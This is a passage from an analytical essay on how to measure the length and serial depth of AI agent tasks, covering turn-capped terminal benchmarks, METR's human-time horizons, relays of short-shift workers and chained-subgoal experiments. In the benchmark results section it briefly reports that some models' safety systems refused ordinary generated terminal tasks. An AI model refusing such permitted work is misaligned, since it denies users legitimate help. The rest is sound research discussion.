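The models did the same work in fewer turns by reasoning more. A run at the smallest passing cap issued about as many command lines as a run without a cap, but on the tasks with a D of 1, the single-turn runs generated roughly twice as many tokens.

The 94% may not hold for generated tasks in general, because a task that no model solves gets no estimate. The audit sampled 610 tasks, and more than half, mainly from FACET and RST, went unsolved. If every unsolved task were deep, the share within three turns would fall to 278 of 610, or 46%. That is unlikely, because unsolved tasks can also be broken, or shallow but hard. Failed runs were not especially long either, as the average run across all sampled tasks, solved or not, took 6 to 13 turns depending on the dataset. The audit also left out tasks with large downloads or slow builds,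 which would have added waiting turns, and mostly sampled tasks that some model had already passed.

### Does depth make a task harder?

Other groups have published how often various models pass each task in the two human-curated datasets. Because long tasks tend to be both deep and laborious, Huang and colleagues used a rank partial correlation, which replaces every value by its rank and relates two quantities after removing the linear effect of a third. With W held constant, the correlation between depth and pass rate is −0.31 over the 105 solved tasks of the two sets, and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone. Deeper tasks tend to be harder, but a correlation of −0.31 means that depth accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rank that work does not explain. The number of turns taken without a cap has no clear relation to the pass rate once depth is held constant (+0.06, with a 95%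 interval from −0.18 to +0.26).

The link could be an artefact. If a model rarely passes a task, both its runs may fail even at a sufficient cap, which raises D for the hard tasks. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation on tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed in both runs without a cap, where this should be rare. The correlation for the human-curated sets strengthened to −0.43. It's harder to rule out that D reflects effort that W doesn't measure. Counting tokens or characters instead of lines gives nearly the same ranking of tasks, but a ten-line solution can still take far more thought than a hundred-line one.

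Terminal-Bench's own difficulty ratings seem to reflect something like depth. Of the sampled tasks, 9 of the 11 rated hard need at least two turns, compared with 8 of the 28 rated easy or medium.

Another comparison splits the human-curated tasks into four groups, at a depth of 2 and at the median W. Pass rates are scaled so that the lowest in a dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. Tasks high in both depth and work average 0.29, while the other three groups lie between 0.53 and 0.59. Tasks seem to be harder only when they combine a lot of work with having to read a result. But the dividing line for depth is very low, and few of these tasks have a D of even 5, so the comparison is weak evidence about chains of forty turns.

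### Tasks built to be deep

To get longer chains, Huang and colleagues had an AI agent build tasks inside 136 environments containing real software. The agent builds each task in segments, usually six. For each segment, it writes the instruction, carries it out in the environment, and only then writes the reference solution and the checks. The next segment starts from the resulting state, and later segments use what earlier ones produced. A task counts as finished only if its reference solution works from the beginning in a fresh copy of the environment. 105 tasks did, at a cost of about $1.08 each.

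Every segment has at least one key step where the usual approach fails in that environment, and the agent can discover this only by running the commands. In one task, the agent has to pack installed software into an archive that works elsewhere. A plain archive unpacks without error, but its files contain absolute paths to their old location, so the software fails until the agent makes the paths relative. The instruction describes what the verifier will check but not this problem. When the researchers removed the key step from the reference solutions, the checks failed in 598 of 604 segments. The following segment failed in only 421 of 500 cases, so about one link in six is weaker than intended.

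DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of the 105 tasks. Their median D is 40, and their median W is 315 lines. Successful runs without a cap took a median of 45 turns and 12.7 minutes, so at most about a dozen of those turns could have been full-minute waits.

The harness delivers the segments one at a time, and each takes at least one turn, which could create depth artificially. To check, Huang and colleagues took 25 tasks and merged each task's segments into a single instruction. Eight tasks passed at the original turn cap but no lower, nine failed within that cap, and eight passed at a lower one. The researchers conclude that depth did not decrease for 68% of the tasks, counting the nine failures. But those nine may have failed only because a single long instruction is harder to follow, and a drop of one cap can mean going from 40 turns to 20. The test does support the weaker conclusion that delivery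 alone does not explain the depth, since even a task that falls from 40 turns to 20 is far deeper than the six turns needed to deliver the segments.

The researchers then ran six models twice on every task without a cap. Pass rates ranged from 17% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 47% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol leaves out 7 tasks and the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaves out 15 because the models gave no valid result on them, mostly because their providers' safety systems refused the requests. Of the 90 tasks for which all six models had results, 29 were not passed by any model.

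These rates do not show how much of the difficulty comes from depth. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and 0.88⁶ is about 46%. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%, and 0.74⁶ is about 16%. Six unrelated tasks with the same success rates would give the same totals. Many failures have little to do with long chains. GLM-5.3-Flash submitted its work within three turns, without checking it, in 20% of runs, and crashed its own terminal session in another 13%. Among the solved tasks, deeper ones had lower pass rates when W was held constant, with a correlation of −0.29, but the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to −0.02.

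Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on successful segments from these tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 2.6% to 4.9%, and on an easier set from 3.4% to 9.1%. The only baseline is the same model before training, so the gain may come from practice in any kind of terminal. Meng and colleagues raised a larger Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 7.9% to 31.8% with tasks they had selected for difficulty, not depth.

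## Whether human completion time measures depth

Huang and colleagues estimated the depth of a few hundred terminal tasks, but the best-known figures for the length of agent tasks are METR's human completion times. A growing time horizon means that agents can get through longer chains of dependent steps only if human time grows with a task's span, and not just with its work.

### How METR times a task

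*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, describes the procedure. For most tasks longer than a minute, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, called baseliners. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

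A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of people's successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), while an ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better.

METR leaves failed attempts out of its human completion times. Many baseliners failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI, such as boredom, and the payment scheme encouraged them to give up early. But on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that counting only the successes probably makes these tasks look shorter than they are.

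The seven tasks from RE-Bench have no measured completion time. METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, so it rates each task at eight hours. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. One task is to speed up a program that trains a language model, and someone could spend eight hours or eighty on it. The eight-hour rating is a time budget, so it doesn't measure how many steps depend on one another.

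METR then fits a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Human completion time is the only property of the task in the formula.

### From one person's hours to the span

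A person working alone does one step at a time, including steps a colleague could have done meanwhile. Her completion time therefore measures the total work and gives only an upper limit on the span.

METR excludes tasks that split trivially, which removes the worst cases, such as the thousand maths problems, but not every task with a span much shorter than its work. The sixty-hour program with a span of 21 hours would probably be allowed, because nobody can write the modules before the design exists or skip the integration.

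Converting human time to span requires assuming that parallelism (work divided by span) is about the same for short and long tasks. If it were 2 for every task, the span would always be half the human time, and the span would double whenever the time horizon doubled. But parallelism may well rise with task length. Suppose it is 1.5 for one-hour tasks and 6 for 32-hour tasks. The spans are then 40 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes, so five doublings of the time horizon would amount to only three doublings of the span.

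Differences in parallelism would not change the broad ordering of tasks by span. Human completion times in METR's suite differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, and parallelism surely varies much less. A four-hour task almost certainly has a longer span than a four-minute one, but it could easily have a shorter span than a two-hour one.

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In the original study, a line fitted to the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates. This doesn't show that serial depth is responsible, because adding independent pieces also lowers the chance of success, as with the forty modules.

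The shape of the decline in success as human time increases doesn't help much either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compares it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. Success would decay this way if every extra minute carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The two methods rank the models in nearly the same way, and the paper treats the fitted horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not "measurements of a mechanism".

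The relation between time and difficulty is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, and let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range, but the curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If human time measured chain length and longer chains made tasks harder, a 25-minute task should be clearly harder than a 3-minute one.

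Tasks that take humans a similar amount of time can vary widely in difficulty for AI models. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Human completion time cannot explain this variation, but depth might explain some of it.

### "Serial human labor"

In METR's note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, describes the horizon as "serial human labor". One person's labor is always serial in the sense that she does one hour of it after another, even when she is solving the thousand maths problems, so the phrase does not have to mean that each hour depends on the last. If it means only that one person does the hours in sequence, then an agent with a four-hour horizon can often do what takes one person four hours, but four people might or might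 not be able to do the same work in one.

The definition is harder to apply to longer tasks. Kwa points out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most tasks that take people months require collaboration. If five people spend three months on a project, they do fifteen person-months of work, but the span is three months at most. METR's method would use the time one person needs to finish the project alone, but if the project requires an engineer, a designer and a lawyer, one person may not be able to do it all.

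Kwa also asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or that it could do the whole job independently. He thinks there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves repeated interaction with a human.

### What else grows with human time

Longer tasks may need rarer knowledge. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by a co-author of METR's paper, suggests that the rule against trivial splitting could cause this. Many of METR's long tasks are cryptography or machine learning challenges, which require know-how that is hard to find through a search engine. The post calls this an unlikely explanation for METR's results, since the models seem to know these fields well, but a possible reason why AIs fail at large tasks in general. It also mentions that long tasks call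 for more design judgement and more care in allocating time and computing power. Either of these demands could make a task harder without adding dependent steps.

The same post cautions against treating human time as proportional to the number of steps an agent takes. If each step carried the same risk, an agent's failure rate would stay constant during a run, but in practice it falls as the task goes on.

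Baseliners also spend a lot of time getting oriented. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Overall, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to do port forwarding (a way of redirecting network traffic). If this overhead varies from task to task, it could partly explain why human time predicts so little in the 2-to-30-minute range.

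In a small experiment on one of METR's own code repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. One issue required simple comments in ten Python files, and writing a comment in one file hardly depended on having written one in another. A maintainer needed about five minutes and a contractor needed 93, presumably because the contractor had to learn the code and its tools. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed at this issue in about thirty runs between them, so the contractor's time was the better guide to how the models would do. This is a single case, but it shows that human time can predict AI failure for reasons other than depth.

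People also work by trial and correction more than agents do. A person who writes ten small functions and tests each before starting the next completes a chain of ten steps, while an agent that writes all ten correctly in one reply uses one turn. In such cases, the human's completion time reflects dependencies that come from how she works and that the agent does not face.

Comparisons between fields lead to a similar conclusion. Kwa reports that time horizons are about the same for mathematics as for software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks, partly because the models' visual perception is poor. An hour of clicking through windows is unlikely to contain 100 times as many dependent steps as an hour of mathematics.

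*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay on METR's measure, argues that time is not a common unit of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. A commenter on the essay replies that a measure of difficulty should depend on the record of mental moves someone made to solve the problem, and that total time is the simplest such measure. The number of moves that had to wait for earlier ones is a more specific measure, and it can't be determined from completion time alone.

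### Few measured times for the longest tasks

The evidence is weakest for the long tasks, where the difference between work and span matters most. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In January 2026 Kwa wrote that most of the longer tasks lacked measured times and that, as his colleague Tom Cunningham had noticed, a consistent error in their lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. Experts probably estimate a task's length by adding up the time for each part, so their estimates are likely to be of work too.

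Kwa gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and since 8 May 2026 it has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart the same day, and Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, describe the chart as ending with that model. They see no reason to assume that difficulty would keep rising with human time in the same way on longer tasks.

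### Timing the same task with several team sizes

The direct way to separate work from span is to time people alone and in teams on the same tasks. If one person takes T₁ hours and the best possible team of p people takes Tₚ hours, the limits from parallel computing can be rearranged to give limits on the span:

(pTₚ − T₁)/(p − 1) ≤ T∞ ≤ Tₚ

For a task that takes one person eight hours, the time of a four-person team would be informative:

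| Time for four people | Span is at least | Span is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0 hours | 2 hours |
| 5 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |

Real teams lose time explaining things to each other, so they would take longer than the best possible time. The upper limit would still hold, but the lower limit might not. Another definition of the horizon uses a relay of people who each work on the task for a short stint. This would not reveal the span, because the people still work one after another.

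The experiment would need many people, because nobody can attempt the same task twice without remembering the solution. Nguyen and Fithian say that METR typically collects about four attempts per task. Four attempts each by individuals, pairs and teams of four would take 28 people for a single task. With enough tasks, researchers could compare those that have the same work but different spans and check which ones agents fail. There seems to be no published study of this kind. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human time from how well models perform, which avoids timing people on every new benchmark. But it calibrates its scale to human completion times, so it cannot separate work from span either.

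An easier test would compare human time with interaction depth. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they use difficulty ratings from Terminal-Bench's task authors instead of times. On the 37 tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved, the rank partial correlation between rating and depth is 0.55 with work held constant (95% interval 0.29 to 0.75). The correlation between rating and work with depth held constant is only 0.16, and its interval includes zero. Task authors therefore seem to rate a task as hard because it is deep rather than because it is laborious. Completion time may not follow the same pattern, however, since a tedious task can take many hours without being hard.

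Running turn-capped evaluation on METR's own tasks would need METR's help, because METR keeps most of them private so that AI systems do not train on them. The results would also need careful interpretation, because several of the long tasks involve training AI models. Waiting for a training run adds to both a person's hours and an agent's turns, so human time and measured depth could rise together even if the task required no more decisions from either.

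## Whether a relay of short-term workers could finish the task

Members of a team can work side by side on independent parts of a job, which finishes it sooner only if the span is short. They can also work in relay, where each person does a shift, leaves notes and hands the job to somebody new. A relay saves no time, but nobody has to spend long on the job. It can work even for an unbroken chain of steps, as long as each worker has little to pass on.

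Whether a relay can finish a job depends on the carried state, the information that must pass from one part of the job to the next. The span alone doesn't determine this. In repeated squaring, an extreme case, no team could shorten 21 hours of work, but 21 computers could each do one hour and pass a single remainder to the next. Twenty-one hours of the debugging METR describes has the same span, but the notes would have to cover every guess so far, the test that ruled it out and anything odd that somebody noticed.

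A project's decomposed time horizon is the minimum time each worker in a large relay must spend on it for the relay to finish. If newcomers could finish a project in one-week shifts but not in one-day shifts, its decomposed horizon is between a day and a week, whether one person working alone would need a month or ten years.

### Months of work or a few days?

The measure comes from an April 2026 discussion of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The post covers large software engineering (SWE) tasks that need no new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. Greenblatt estimated that in early March, publicly available models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, if the AI could spend roughly what a human would cost. He estimated that this was about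 20 times their horizon on tasks like METR's; he had previously expected a factor of four. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post by a METR staff member, gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks.

Greenblatt drew part of his evidence from testing models on two software projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the models completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and the models sometimes chose bad priorities or stopped too early, so he had to nudge them to keep going.

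One commenter questioned what those months meant. The commenter argued that if an AI can use unlimited computing, a better measure is the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people could solve the task with each person working on it for only T hours. For the projects in Greenblatt's post, the answer might be a few days or a week. On this view, the AI has shown that it can repeatedly do a few days' work on jobs that tolerate a constant turnover of workers.

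Greenblatt agreed that the figure might be only a few days under this definition, but he had meant an AI that costs between 1% and 100% of what people would cost, not one with unlimited spending. He therefore suggested a version with a limit. An AI has a decomposed horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team of people who each get a week before being replaced, and who together use at most about 100 times the hours the task would normally need. This version rates an AI, whereas the commenter had asked about a task.

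Without some limit, the measure breaks down. Each worker could type one possible program and run the tests on it, and with enough workers, one would eventually find a program that passes. Every task with tests would then have a decomposed horizon of a few minutes.

A limit of 100 times is still generous. Suppose a job needs W hours of productive work, and each newcomer spends h hours catching up before doing anything useful. With shifts of T hours, the relay uses

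total hours = W × T / (T − h)

If each new worker on a 1,000-hour job needs six hours to catch up, the job takes about 1,180 hours in total with 40-hour shifts and 4,000 hours with 8-hour shifts. The total reaches 100 times the original 1,000 hours only when shifts are about six hours and four minutes long. In this simple model, the decomposed horizon is almost exactly the time a newcomer needs to catch up. Real projects are harder, because catching up probably takes longer as the project grows, and a newcomer who has misunderstood something can undo other people's work.

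Greenblatt pointed out that an AI with a one-week decomposed horizon might speed up AI research a lot, because it could take on projects of several years if a relay of one-week workers could finish them. An ordinary one-week horizon would suggest a much smaller speedup. He also doubted that people are the right comparison. AI agents can take in complicated but clearly written notes very quickly, so they may become better than people at working in relay. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* describes a relay in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the first agent sets up a progress file and later agents update it.

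The disagreement is partly about words, but the commenter also predicted that if AIs do well on these projects mainly because the work is easy to hand over, they should do noticeably worse on projects of the same length that a giant team of newcomers could not finish.

### What tests do for the next worker

The commenter described how a relay could rebuild an existing program. A newcomer picks one failing test, runs the original program to see what should happen, writes the missing code, and reruns the other tests to check that nothing else has broken. The newcomer doesn't need to know why earlier workers did what they did, because the original program serves as the specification and the failing tests show what remains to be done. Mistakes also matter less, because the tests reveal many of them to the next worker. Searching for security flaws also suits a relay, because different people can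 look in different places and then follow up the best leads.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, consists of tasks of this kind. An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. It can run the original program on any input, read its documentation, see some of the tests and score its code on those tests as often as it likes. Epoch AI withholds about a third of the tests so that an agent cannot pass by storing the right answers. The agent solves the task only if its program gives exactly the right output on every test, including the hidden ones.

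When a run outgrows the context window, the model continues from a summary. The run is then a kind of relay in which the same model works every shift and knows about earlier shifts only from the summary and the files. Tom Adamczewski, who led the benchmark's development, said in an interview with Epoch AI that models can keep working for many times the size of their context window. He said they can do this because the specification is precise enough for them to know how far they have got.

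Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its best version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks, but nobody has timed one, and Adamczewski calls such figures guesses. The 4-to-1 overhead in the example above would raise the cost to about $1,000, which is still far less than an engineer earns in several weeks.

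In June 2026, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none could finish the largest ones. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. A single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

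MirrorCode doesn't settle the dispute between Greenblatt and the commenter, because nobody has had a relay of people try the same tasks. It is also an imperfect model of a job for newcomers. Epoch AI points out that the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program, which is probably the hardest part to do one failing test at a time. Some of the models' success may also come from memory, because the original programs are public and the models probably saw their code in training. Epoch AI thinks memorisation did not dominate the results, since models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had apparently seen.

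AIs may instead do so well on easily checked tasks because they have had more practice, since AI companies can train models on any task that a computer can score. Greenblatt thinks that easy checking helps both in training and during the task itself, while the commenter thinks that for very long projects the ease of handing over the work matters most. One of Greenblatt's observations supports the commenter. Some tasks are easy for a company to score during training but hard for the AI to check while it works. If practice were the main cause, AIs should do nearly as well on these as on tasks they can check themselves. Greenblatt's impression, in the Redwood Research post, is that their performance is much closer to that on tasks nobody can check easily, but he gives no measurements.

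A relay that relies on tests will also miss the mistakes that the tests miss. The commenter expects a giant team of newcomers to make a huge number of mistakes in whatever the tests don't cover, and to write code that is hard to maintain. AI-built copies of programs now fail in roughly this way. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults from real software. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes. The tests rarely rejected valid repairs. In a check of 27 faults, the maintainers found only one where this had happened.

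Many tasks have no such tests. METR extended its measurements in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and some of the new tasks call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A relay would have trouble with work like this because the next worker has no quick way to tell whether the last one made progress. But these results may also just reflect poor judgement, which would hurt the models equally on a ten-minute task.

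### The gap between 50% and 90% reliability

Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AIs would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days. Another reader of the post noticed that a constant risk of a fatal mistake, the simplest account of failure, can't explain a gap this wide.

On that account, the chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−λt), where λ is the risk per hour. It falls to 90% at t = −ln(0.9)/λ and to 50% at t = −ln(0.5)/λ, so the ratio of the two horizons is

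ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6

whatever the risk is. With a 50% horizon of 4,000 hours, or about two working years, the 90% horizon should be about 600 hours, or 15 weeks. If it is actually a day or so, failures do not come from a steady risk.

The reader suggested that some tasks contain a "trap", a part that needs a new idea or good taste and that the AI fails at however long it works. The chance of a trap would rise only slowly with the task's length. The table compares the two accounts, using made-up values that agree at 4,000 hours. In the right-hand column, 10% of 8-hour tasks have a trap, and the share rises by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in length.

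| Human hours | Success with a constant risk | Success if only traps cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 80 | 99% | 75% |
| 800 | 87% | 60% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 0.1% | 35% |

Greenblatt replied that he held a similar view, but expected the difference to be one of degree because nearly every task requires some taste. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some tasks of about two hours and never solved others, which also fits this account. Failed attempts in MirrorCode pass most of the tests, which fits too, but an agent that ran out of its budget would produce the same pattern.

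A trap would stop a relay if one worker had to spend longer than a shift on it, or if it required a judgement that none of the workers could make. Longer shifts would not help with the second kind, which might take only an hour. The wide gap is therefore good evidence that a few parts of these tasks cause most of the failures, but it doesn't show that those parts are long.

### Can any project be cut into shifts?

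Some people expect the limit on task length to disappear once agents are good enough. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that at some horizon T, an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others) should be able to cut a project of any length into pieces of T hours. The commenter tentatively guesses that eight hours would be enough for most tasks. Others have suggested that AIs with reliable horizons of a month would be no more limited by length than people are. These thresholds differ by a factor of about 20, and neither comes from an experiment.

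Planned Obsolescence gives a reason to expect such a threshold. Several people can almost never split an hour of debugging. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, splits a little better, but the parts keep affecting one another. In a month-long software project, different people can work on the checkout page and the inventory page, and projects that take years nearly always have smaller milestones. The author suspects that most of these multi-year projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. A mathematician's year on one hard conjecture might be an exception. If this is right, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers.

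The author doubts that this would fully work, because people on large projects benefit from a sense of the whole that never gets into the task-tracking software. It might take two months to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this sense to do it. That is about 350 working hours, far more than the 80 hours each agent in the relay can manage, so the relay would fail at the planning stage unless the agents could also do the planning in shifts. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than any human team would. The author doesn't know how much that will help.

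A relay may fail at a task it could finish in principle, because its workers do not know in advance which information they can discard. Suppose that in the third hour of a debugging job an engineer sees one request take twice as long as usual. It has nothing to do with the fault she is repairing, so she leaves it out of her notes. Twelve hours later, it would have explained the last remaining fault. Someone who knew the whole solution could write a short and sufficient note, but she has to write hers without that knowledge. Tests reduce this problem, since a later worker can often rediscover what the notes omit by running the program again. They help less if the slow request happened only once, or if the missing information is the reason for a decision.

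Experiments with people suggest that very short shifts make work much harder. The research nonprofit Ought studied "factored cognition", in which many people each see very little of a hard problem and make a small contribution to solving it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought used short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was sound. Their combined judgements exposed some of the false claims, but participants disagreed a lot about individual steps, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

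Reading one step of an argument takes minutes, whereas the relays in the April 2026 discussion have shifts of days. The commenter who proposed these relays said that factored cognition involves much shorter shifts, tasks that are much harder to divide, and much larger slowdowns. Ought's participants also had nothing like a test suite for checking whether they were right. Nobody seems to have tried having people take turns of an hour, a day or a week on the same large project.

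## Experiments that lengthen the chain and hold other things fixed

Huang and colleagues found that deeper terminal tasks tend to have lower pass rates, but the tasks also differed in subject, software and required skills. An experiment can better isolate the effect of depth by keeping the same steps and changing only which steps depend on which.

Suppose a model gets ten school maths problems in one prompt. In the separate version, every problem states all its numbers. In the chained version, each problem after the first uses the previous answer in place of one of its numbers. The two versions need to match in number of steps, difficulty of steps and approximate text length, so that any difference in the results would come from the dependencies.

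The scoring method also affects the comparison. If the model gets each problem right 90% of the time and passes only when all ten answers are right, it passes about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) on either version. If it earns a mark for each right answer instead, it averages 90% on the separate version but only 59% on the chained one, because an early mistake makes every later answer wrong. The model is equally good at each step in both versions, so this gap would not show that dependent steps are harder.

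When a study has no separate version, the product of the success rates on single steps can stand in for it. If a model does worse than this product, something about the long version makes the steps harder. If it does better, its mistakes may come in clusters, or the task may not need every step. None of the seven studies in this section meets all the conditions for a clean test.

### Benchmarks that mix length with dependency

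*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require outside tools such as databases and web services. A model gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in three separate attempts. The models' average success rate was 39% on tasks that need one or two tools, 23% on tasks that need three or four, and 13% on tasks that need five or more.

Kamiński and colleagues define a task's length as the depth of its chain of tool calls, and they conclude that longer dependency chains are the main source of difficulty. But these three groups are based on the number of tools, and a task with five tools may consist of five lookups that an agent can do in any order. Tasks with more tools probably differ in other ways too. The hardest tasks, at about 14%, were those in which an agent must choose among several servers or combine them, and tasks with many tools are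 more likely to require this.

The benchmark also replays recorded responses so that every model faces the same conditions, and it returns an error for any call missing from the recording. An agent that finds a valid but unrecorded route therefore fails, and tasks with more calls give more chances for this to happen. The researchers did record which results must come before others in each task, which would let them compare five-tool tasks that have a strict order with five-tool tasks that have none. That would come much closer to a clean test.

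*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "dependency" in a different sense, in which a question has a long dependency if the evidence for its answer is scattered through a long text. Its 1,934 questions concern legal cases, companies' annual reports, records of video games, and code. The texts run from 16,000 to 2 million tokens, and the best of ten models scored 59.2%. Some questions require comparing several companies over several years. The figures are far apart, but a reader can look them up in any order, so the chain has about two steps (find the figures, then compare them) however long the reports are.

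The questions about code are closer to a real chain, because following one call reveals where to look for the next. The model has to work out how many calls separate two functions that are two to five calls apart. One code repository could supply both two-call and five-call questions, which would keep the text the same and change only the chain. Across the benchmark as a whole, text length has its own effect. When a text was too long for a model's context window, He and colleagues cut out the middle, so some wrong answers may reflect missing evidence.

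### Two subgoals in a fixed order

A smaller experiment changes the order requirement and keeps the number of subgoals the same. It uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which an agent chooses commands to move around and handle objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested three decision models, which give a probability for each allowed action instead of writing text. They also tested two ordinary language models with reasoning switched off. They queried these in a similar way, using two methods for one of them.

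Some of the tasks require the agent to put two objects in one place, such as two pencils in a drawer, and the agent can move either pencil first. Others require the agent to change an object's state and put the object somewhere, such as a heated mug on a side table. These also have two subgoals, but the agent has to heat the mug before putting it down. The table gives success rates.

| Model | Two objects, any order | Clean, then place | Heat, then place | Cool, then place |
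|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 70.8% | 11.1% | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 83.3% | 55.6% | 18.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT Decisions | 62.5% | 29.6% | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 79.2% | 22.2% | 31.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, constrained | 75.0% | 33.3% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |

Every model did worse on every kind of ordered task. The groups are small (18.8% would be 3 successes in 16 tasks), and each model tried each task once, but the pattern is too consistent to be chance. The comparison is still not a clean test because Liu and colleagues do not report matching the number or difficulty of the steps. For example, heating a mug requires a trip to the microwave and a different command, while moving a second pencil repeats what the agent just did with the first.

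A follow-up experiment controls these factors better. The researchers collected 116 situations in which the agent was at the destination with an object it had not yet cleaned, heated or cooled, and changed only the goal, for instance from "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug". With the full goal, JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down at once and 14.6% to actions towards the required change. With the shorter goal, the probability of actions towards the change rose to 77.6%. The other five models shifted in the same direction, so the models could usually do the required step but, given the full goal, put more probability on the subgoal they could finish immediately.

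A habit of doing the nearest thing first does no harm with two pencils, since either order works, but it makes the mug task fail. That habit alone might explain most of the gap. It is a fault in choosing the next action, and a chain of two subgoals is too short to show whether models also struggle to carry out long chains. Telling the models to consider possible dependencies hardly helped, changing success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. Adding a worked example about a mug raised the constrained Qwen model's success rate from 41.7% to 58.3% but lowered Decider v1.2's from 89.7% to 85.3%.

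### Whether chains fail more often than their steps predict

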